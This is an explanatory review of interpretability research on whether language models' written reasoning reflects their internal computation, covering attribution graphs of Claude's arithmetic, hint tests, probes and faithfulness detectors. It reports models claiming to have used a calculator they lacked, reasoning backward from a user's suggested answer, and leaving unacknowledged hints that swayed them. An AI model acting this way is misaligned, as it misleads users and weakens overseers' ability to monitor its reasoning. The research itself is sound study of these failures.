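Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. It learns to add because training adjusts its weights to improve its predictions, and the resulting mechanism need not resemble any method a person has written down. This account is plausible, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test it.

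Later work is consistent with this mismatch. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, a model's ability to report faithfully on its decisions lagged far behind its ability to make them, then emerged sharply. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models cannot always explain themselves but can learn to with further training. A model trained this way explained its own computations more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. Training may therefore be able to reduce the mismatch.

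Some evidence also suggests that self-explanations contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared each model's explanations with those from a different family of models that had given the same answers, and found that the model's own explanations were more helpful for predicting its behaviour. However, an explanation can help predict behaviour without accurately describing the mechanism. For example, someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every two-digit sum, even though Claude uses a different method.

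Even an accurate explanation would not show that the model had examined its own computation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that processes with and without self-monitoring can produce identical self-reports. Even if Claude did add by the school method, it could have learned its explanation from human-written text, in which case the explanation would be accurate only by coincidence.

### Carries written before the answer

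Claude explained the sum only after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce it. A model that writes out its working first can use that working to reach the answer.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. Dalton could read the carries from the model's internal activity using probes, but changing that activity did not reliably change the sum in the right way. In 64 pairs of problems, Dalton tried to make the model continue as though one carry had been different. One method produced the expected answer in 1.6 percent of cases for the earliest version and 12.5 percent for the final one, while another method never produced it.

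When Dalton prevented the final version from attending to statements about carries, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked randomly chosen statements. All three versions also answered more accurately when given reasoning written by the final version than when given reasoning written by the earlier two.

So a model that writes "carry the 1" before its answer may be using the carry. Dalton treats a written step's influence on the answer as making faithfulness more likely but not certain. A step can influence the answer and still misrepresent where its content came from, as happened in one of Claude's cosine calculations.

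### Three ways to reach the same digit

Lindsey and colleagues compared three short chains of thought that Claude wrote for math problems. Each problem asked for the "floor" of a number (the number rounded down to a whole number), and each time Claude wrote the digit 8 at the crucial step.

The first problem was floor(5 × √0.64). The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4, which is correct. Claude wrote that the square root is 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the answer. In the graph, features for "64" and for taking a square root activate a feature for the square root of 64, which promotes "8". The reasoning is faithful at this step because the model did take the square root it described.

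The second problem was floor(5 × cos(23423)), with no suggested answer. Claude wrote that "using a calculator" the cosine was about −0.8939, although it had no calculator. It then correctly multiplied by 5 and rounded down to −5. The model appears to have guessed the cosine, since the graph contains no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true.

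In the third case, Lindsey and colleagues repeated the cosine problem but had the user say they got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that 5 times this was about 4, and that the user was right. The graph shows that the 8 in 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 in the problem, through features for dividing by 5. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a cosine that would produce it, which they call motivated reasoning.

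| | Square root, user suggests 4 | Cosine, no suggestion | Cosine, user suggests 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Claude wrote | 0.8 | −0.8939 | 0.8 |
| True value | 0.8 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Claude's final answer | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Source of the 8 in the graph | Square root of 64 | Apparently a guess | 4 divided by 5 |

In the backward step, as in rhyme planning, a later target shapes what the model writes first. The backward step is easier, though, because the target is already in the prompt. Claude had also already written that it would multiply the cosine by 5, and the "5" features in the graph receive input from both that phrase and the problem.

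### How far off the cosine was

An angle of 23,423 radians is 3,727 full turns plus about 5.568 radians, so its true cosine is 0.755. Rounding a full turn from 6.2832 to 6.28 radians would add up to an error of almost 12 radians over 3,727 turns. It is not surprising that a small model can't do this calculation internally.

Five times 0.755 is 3.776, so the correct answer is 3. The guess of −0.8939 has the wrong sign and is off by 1.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, while 0.8 is off by only 0.045. A reader who checked both values with a calculator would probably trust the second chain of reasoning more, but the model derived 0.8 from the user's answer, and it was close only by luck.

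Anthropic calls the user's hint of 4 incorrect. That is true if the angle is in radians, which is the usual convention and the one Claude stated when it had no hint. In degrees, the cosine is 0.921 and the answer is 4. Claude's reasoning would still be wrong, because the cosine is not 0.8 in either unit.

### Suppressing the backward path

To test the graph for the third case, Lindsey and colleagues stopped the response at "cos(23423) ≈ 0." and looked at the probabilities for the model's next token. Without any intervention, "8" had a probability of 67 percent and "9" had 13 percent. Both digits lead to the user's answer, since any cosine from 0.8 up to 1 gives 4 after multiplying by 5 and rounding down.

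They then suppressed five groups of features, one at a time: those for "4", "5", dividing by 5, the result of 4 divided by 5, and saying "8". Each time, features later in the path weakened and "8" stopped being the top prediction. In four of the five tests, "8" was no longer among the six most probable tokens.

Suppressing the "say 8" features predictably made "8" less likely, because those features promote that digit. The results for "4" and "5" are more informative, because a true calculation of the cosine would not depend on the user's 4 and would not use the 5 until the next step.

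In three of the tests the model switched to "4", with a probability of 80 to 97 percent. A cosine of 0.4 would give an answer of 2, so these responses no longer supported the user's answer. This may be because the model still copied the user's number but no longer divided it by 5.

The graph explains only the digit 8. Before reaching that digit, Claude had already written "0." without a minus sign, whereas its guess in the version without a hint was negative. The hint may have influenced the sign too, but a graph that begins at the 8 can't show this.

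### Changing the suggested answer

In a second check, which did not depend on features, Lindsey and colleagues changed the number the user claimed to have got. The table includes the original hint of 4 for comparison.

| User's suggested answer | Cosine Claude wrote | Error in the cosine | Claude's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 3 |
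| 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 4 |

Claude's cosine was exactly one fifth of the suggested answer every time, though a range of values would have worked in each case. For a hint of 3, any cosine from 0.6 up to 0.8 would have worked, including the true one. Claude always chose the lowest value in the range, which is further evidence that it divided the hint by 5.

When the hint was 3, Claude's final answer was correct, but Claude still worked backward from the hint to reach it. The cosine value it gave was also less accurate than the one it gave with the incorrect hint of 4. Checking only the final answer would therefore miss this kind of unfaithful reasoning whenever the user's hint is correct.

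On the square root problem, however, Claude wrote 0.8 and answered 4 whether the user suggested 1, 2 or 3, and it pointed out the disagreement. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) calls an answer that matches a hint "motivated" if the model would have answered differently without the hint, and "aligned" if it would have given the same answer anyway. By this standard, Claude's answer of 4 was aligned for the square root and motivated for the cosine, where it had answered −5 without a hint.

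Even in the square root responses, when given hints of 2 and 3, Claude wrongly wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect, then gave the same result again. A chain of thought can therefore be faithful at the step that produces the answer and misleading elsewhere, so it makes more sense to judge individual steps than to label a whole text faithful or unfaithful.

The cosine case also shows a limit of testing whether written steps affect the answer. Once Claude has written 0.8, multiplying it by 5 gives 4. If a researcher changed the 0.8 and the final answer changed with it, the reasoning would look faithful, even though Claude had worked backward from the answer to get 0.8.

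### What the graphs leave out

The graph for the hinted problem shows what the model did with the user's 4, but not why it attended to that number. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, might be involved. Their method can't test this because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examined conversations in which a user disputes an answer from Gemma 3. The attention heads most closely linked to sycophancy concentrated on the user's objection and the model's own apology, while other heads spread their attention more evenly. Steering the sycophancy-linked heads reduced sycophantic responses. These results suggest where to look in Claude, but agreeing with a hint given in advance is a different situation, so Claude may not use similar heads for it.

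The evidence that Claude invented its first cosine is weaker than the evidence for backward reasoning, because it rests on the absence of a calculation from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have performed a calculation that their method didn't capture. It might, for example, have guessed the first decimal digit, 8, using statistical knowledge that cosines are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0. For a random angle, that digit is 9 about 29 percent of the time, 8 about 12 percent and 0 about 6 percent. Even if the model did calculate something, the result was too far from the true value for the calculation to have succeeded, and the claim about a calculator was still false.

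The prompts were also artificial. Lindsey and colleagues chose a calculation that the model could not do and gave it an answer to agree with, so they had a clear guess about what they would find. Auditing a model is harder when nobody knows which step to suspect. These cases demonstrate that a graph can show when a model describes its computation falsely, but they were not designed to measure how often models do this.

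Lindsey and colleagues asked whether unfaithful reasoning leaves internal signs that are consistent enough for automatic detection. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector based on this idea. For each sentence of a chain of thought, it traces a small circuit from a few informative tokens, which takes much less computation than tracing from every token. It links these circuits into a graph of the whole text and builds a second graph from the model's average internal activity on each sentence. The more the two graphs differ, the more likely the detector is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful.

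The detector outperformed the existing methods that Shen and colleagues tested on four datasets. But the datasets' labels come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the results show that the detector agrees with those labels, not with a known computation. A stronger test would use cases like the cosine problem, in which interventions have already established where the number came from.

Anthropic has also begun to try attribution graphs outside case studies. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a later and larger model, lists them among the interpretability methods Anthropic experimented with as practical tools during the alignment assessment.

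## How common the mismatch is and what it depends on

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude was working backward in the cosine problem by changing the answer the user suggested. Other researchers run a similar check on hundreds of questions at a time, which gives a rough idea of how often models leave out something that influenced their answers. Further experiments examine the models' internals or alter the written reasoning to test when a model needs the reasoning it writes.

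### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option with the hint, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which it does.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

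*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. With further training that rewarded correct answers, the rate rose a little and then levelled off.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size.

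Young scored the same cases in two ways. In the first, a chain of thought counted as faithful if it contained a telltale phrase, such as a reference to the professor in the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The table shows the percentage of cases that counted as faithful under each method.

| Source of the hinted answer | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
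|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| An automated grader | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4 | 79.4 |

The professor hints have the highest rate under one method and the second lowest under the other. Models apparently tend to mention the professor but often don't admit relying on the professor's opinion.

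DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test with Claude as the judge, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and different scoring could explain the gap. A model's faithfulness rate is therefore specific to the hints and scoring rule used to measure it.

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words suggesting that the model was acknowledging the hint. On average, 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged it, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it is weak evidence of concealment because a final answer normally leaves out most of the working. Still, someone who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

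Comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness differently.

### What a missing hint means

A hint test can detect that an explanation left something out, but it doesn't show what the model computed, and an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that Turpin and colleagues essentially ruled out one simple picture, in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The reasoning could still have contributed to the answer.

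In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested this on three small Llama and Gemma models. By the usual hint test, at least 80 percent of the switched answers came with unfaithful reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one, so the models had been using the text even though it did not mention the hint. In a separate causal analysis, they found that unmentioned hints acted partly through the written reasoning.

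This shows that the text mattered, but not that it was accurate. Claude's invented cosine affected its answer too.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B acknowledged a professor's hint at least once on almost 90 percent of questions, while the two Llama models stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts barely raised the rate when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a visual mark beside the answer. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase for professor hints as evidence that single explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a user normally reads only one chain of thought, and even if each attempt had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89 percent of the time.

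Whether a model mentions a hint also seems to depend on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found that on 445 logic puzzles DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

### Answers the model has before it reasons

A more direct approach is to look for the answer inside a model before it has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked four kinds of yes-or-no question and ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:".

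The researchers averaged the residual stream at the final colon over questions that the model went on to answer with "yes" and subtracted the average over those it answered with "no". They used the resulting direction as a probe on new questions. The probe's score (AUC) is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

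| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The probe did best on the tasks where written reasoning helped least. In the other four models, its score on logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78, so those models probably computed much of the answer during the written reasoning.

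Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the residual stream while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same length. In one case, the model supported its changed answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it wrote true statements and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

The steering shows that the direction influences the answer. It is weaker evidence that the early decision influences the answer, because the researchers steered at every token after the prompt, not just at the colon. In a reasoning model, steering flipped few answers, whether along the probe's direction or random ones.

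A model can also abandon an early answer. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20 percent of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probe was nearly perfect.

### Writing on after the answer is clear

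Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for early answers in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They cut off each chain of thought at successive points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A trained probe read the model's internal activity.
- A prompt forced the model to answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one.

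On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader did not match their accuracy until much later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually for all three methods.

The researchers measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the text reader gained accuracy, with zero meaning that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning was performative even on the harder GPQA Diamond questions. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA Diamond, with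 similar accuracy.

An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. The model could favour an option from the start and use its written reasoning to check it, and the answer would stay the same if the check confirmed that option. Some apparent changes of mind also seem to be real. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in confidence, although the shift did not consistently happen at the same step.

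*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a way to find the step at which a model commits to its final answer. The researchers cut off the chain of thought after each step and sampled answers, then trained probes to recognise that step from the model's activity. In most settings, the probes detected the step on time or shortly afterwards in more than 90 percent of chains of thought.

For some problems, the model does not have the answer early on. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports tests of small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Accuracy was 14 percent when the researchers stopped the reasoning after two steps, 27 percent after three and 56 percent when they let it finish.

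### Task difficulty

The same paper describes a problem with tests that insert errors into a finished chain of thought. The models tended to copy the answer written in the text instead of following the steps again. An error in the middle may therefore have no effect simply because the right answer still appears at the end.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided this problem by cutting off the text right after the altered step and making the model continue. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, changed a number or inserted a false claim in one step, and checked whether the new answer was wrong. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

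| Questions | Gemma's normal accuracy (%) | Answers that became wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The inserted errors were numerical in GSM8K and verbal in the other two sets, so Jia and Mu also tested verbal errors in GSM8K and numerical errors in harder problems. False claims made only 6.5 percent of GSM8K answers wrong, while changed numbers made 64.5 percent of answers wrong on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of error. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output followed fewer errors overall, and difficulty made less difference.

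Jia and Mu's experiment shows that on easy tasks the model could do without the altered step. This is narrower than their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on such tasks, because Gemma could still write out the correct calculation after that step and may have needed to do so. The small Qwen models did need their written steps on GSM8K.

On hard tasks, a model may follow an error because it depends on the text, or because it isn't good enough at the task to notice the mistake. Jia and Mu define difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so their figures can't separate these two explanations. They limit their claims to whether the text affects the answer.

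### Steps that look important

Inserting an error forces the model to continue from text it did not write. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without changing any of them. They had small Qwen3 models continue their own reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then counted how often the model reached its original answer. The advantage of a step is

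advantage = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before the step)

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This left the probability of its final answer unchanged. In a later step that reads much like the first, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

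Steps that changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points were fairly rare but more common on harder problems. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. A model trained to do this came close to that limit, but only on solutions with wrong answers.

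Du and colleagues also found that Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61 percent of responses with its thinking mode on, compared with 24 percent with it off. They conclude that with thinking mode on, the model effectively solves more of the problems before the response begins. This doesn't follow, because each of the 50 continuations includes the rest of the written reasoning. A model that reliably works out the answer in writing would also score high from the start, even if it could not answer without writing. Similarly, a step with no advantage may still be necessary if the model would otherwise have written something equivalent.

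### The Jacobian lens

The probes in these studies look for a final answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool that can also detect intermediate steps the model never writes down. It finds directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the stream after the last layer, at that position and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

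J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t

where *h* is the residual stream. A single prompt would mix a concept's general tendency to make the model say a word with the way the model uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging isolates the general tendency. To read the stream at a given layer and position, the researchers calculate

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h(ℓ, t)))

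Here *norm* is the model's final rescaling, *W* is the matrix that produces the logits, and *softmax* converts logits into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of the words this activity would, on average, lead the model to say.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives readable results from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output. About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the residual stream.

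They affect the model's reasoning despite their small share. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

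After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens also showed a planned rhyme, "fight", at the start of the next line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word influenced the word before it. The researchers made these swaps at every position, so this experiment doesn't show where Claude stores the plan.

### Removing the unspoken words

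Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active word directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. It did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage.

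The removal did much less damage on GSM8K when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down the intermediate steps reduces the need to hold them internally. This result is some of the best evidence that a chain of thought can replace work the model would otherwise do internally.

Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without these directions. This claim is too broad, since Claude could still answer exam questions and solve many maths problems with written reasoning.

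Anthropic also asked an outside interpretability researcher for a public review. The reviewer, whose team reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, considers the paper strong evidence that models have a shared working memory for intermediate steps. The reviewer is more cautious about the lens itself:

- It misses concepts that no single token expresses, and it will sometimes show words that play no part in the computation.
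- It shows what a model is storing, but not how the model computed it.
- Errors in the directions matter more when researchers use them to change the model than when they only read them.
- It is better at suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour than at confirming them.

For some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so there is less reason to think the model found the intermediate step first for those prompts.

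### Using the lens to detect unfaithful reasoning

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the lens to build a detector for unfaithful reasoning. They compared faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same question to find the words whose directions best separated the two at different layers and stages of the reasoning. They then used a simple classifier to label new chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, based on the strength of those directions and how it changed along the text.

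Across five datasets, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful cases) was 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model. The best existing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, and guessing would give 0.5.

This is a clear improvement, but the detector would still produce many false alarms if unfaithful reasoning were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 chains of thought were unfaithful and the detector were right 74 percent of the time on both kinds, it would catch 74 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag 234 faithful ones. As with Shen and colleagues' detector, the scores measure only agreement with the datasets' labels.

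### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not explain a model's reasoning, at least without further checks. They say a faithful explanation must be sound, influence the answer and include all the relevant causes, though not every internal operation. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. They would keep using chains of thought for communication, but verify them with methods such as activation patching before relying on them as explanations.

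They think the mismatch arises partly because transformers compute many things in parallel, while text presents one step after another. One of their examples is how Claude adds numbers. They also cite the Hydra effect to explain why deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged. The comparison is loose, because McGrath and colleagues removed layers rather than text, and a model can recalculate a deleted step from the question without any backup component.

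METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies a less demanding standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which is whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. Its experiments suggest that it might. METR recommends treating the text as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning.

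A comment on a forum copy of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gives a reason to expect this to work on difficult tasks. Following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything, but the model may be unable to complete a task with many dependent steps unless it writes some of them down.

The evidence on difficulty mostly supports this argument. The answer was harder to read in advance with probes on logical deduction, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity improved together on GPQA Diamond, and errors spread more on difficult questions. But these results show that the model uses the text, and Barez and colleagues accept that a model can do this even when the text is not a complete account. The argument also assumes that the model can do the task at all. In the cosine example, Claude did not do the calculation in writing, even though it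 could not have done it silently.

Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its output, using the same MMLU questions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In the full 671-billion-parameter model, the probe was accurate almost immediately. A larger model's chain of thought may therefore reveal much less about how it reached its answer than a small model's does on the same question.

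## What the methods miss, and what researchers conclude

If a large model's written reasoning reveals little about how it reached an answer, researchers have to rely on tools for examining its internal computation, which also have limits. An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, and an ablation can understate a component's importance when later components compensate for its loss. Some of the complexity that researchers report may therefore come from the tools.

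### Gaps in attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on only about a quarter of prompts, partly because of error terms. These terms influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produces them. In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, in a prompt with many of its letters scrambled. Claude refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

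A graph also shows only active features, although inactive ones can matter just as much. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that these features were off, but the graph omits them unless the researcher adds them by hand.

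The groups in a simplified graph are partly the researchers' creation. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. A group labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

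Labels for larger components can be just as imprecise. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. Automating the labelling doesn't remove the problem. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent that came close to human experts' explanations on six published circuits, but the model behind it showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits, so agreement with the published labels is weak evidence that they are right.

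### When the stand-in takes a different route

A transcoder can perfectly reproduce a model's activity on its training text but compute that activity differently from the model. Anthropic's researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness.

One example is the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the layer-by-layer graph also shows "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this interaction. If the real model works this way, the cross-layer graph gives the right answer but misrepresents how the model computes it.

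*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same problem in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder represented a calculation of several steps as a sum of single steps. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this, because a chain of three features needs three activations, while one feature that writes directly to all the later layers needs only one. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

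In the Dallas graph, the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" could reflect a real shortcut that bypasses Texas, or a transcoder that turned two steps into one. The graph alone doesn't show which. The evidence for the intermediate Texas step is stronger, because swapping Texas for California changed the real model's answer.

### Checks that agree automatically

When researchers test a graph by steering, part of the result has to match the graph. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates feature B. A has an activity of 4 and a weight to B of 0.5, so it supplies 2 of B's total input of 3. If a researcher removes what A writes to the residual stream, B's input falls to 1. This fall is not new evidence about the model, because it is calculated with the same weight that produced the connection in the graph.

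The procedure also holds the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a layer the researcher chooses. Within that range, other mechanisms in the model can't interfere with the predicted effect. Only later effects, such as the changes in C and in the word, could contradict the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the model's output.

The researchers also have some freedom in how they run these tests. They usually try several stopping layers and use the one with the largest effect. They often have to set features to negative values instead of zero to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. A successful test is therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

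Broader checks gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The team also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its stand-in. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over the following layers. The graphs are more reliable for short stretches of a computation than for long chains.

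### Explaining where a model attends

The first attribution graphs took attention patterns as given. On the multiple-choice question "In what year did World War II end?", Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because it had attended to the "B" in the list, but not how it chose that option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. Before an attention head converts its scores into weights, each score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that is attending (*q*) and the one it may attend to (*k*). If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

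score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here *aᵢ* and *fᵢ* are the activity and direction of a feature at position *q*, *bⱼ* and *gⱼ* are those of a feature at position *k*, and *W* is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend from *q* to *k*.

On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to the option where "correct answer" features were active. They did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The graph still can't fully show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hide some of the inputs to those features.

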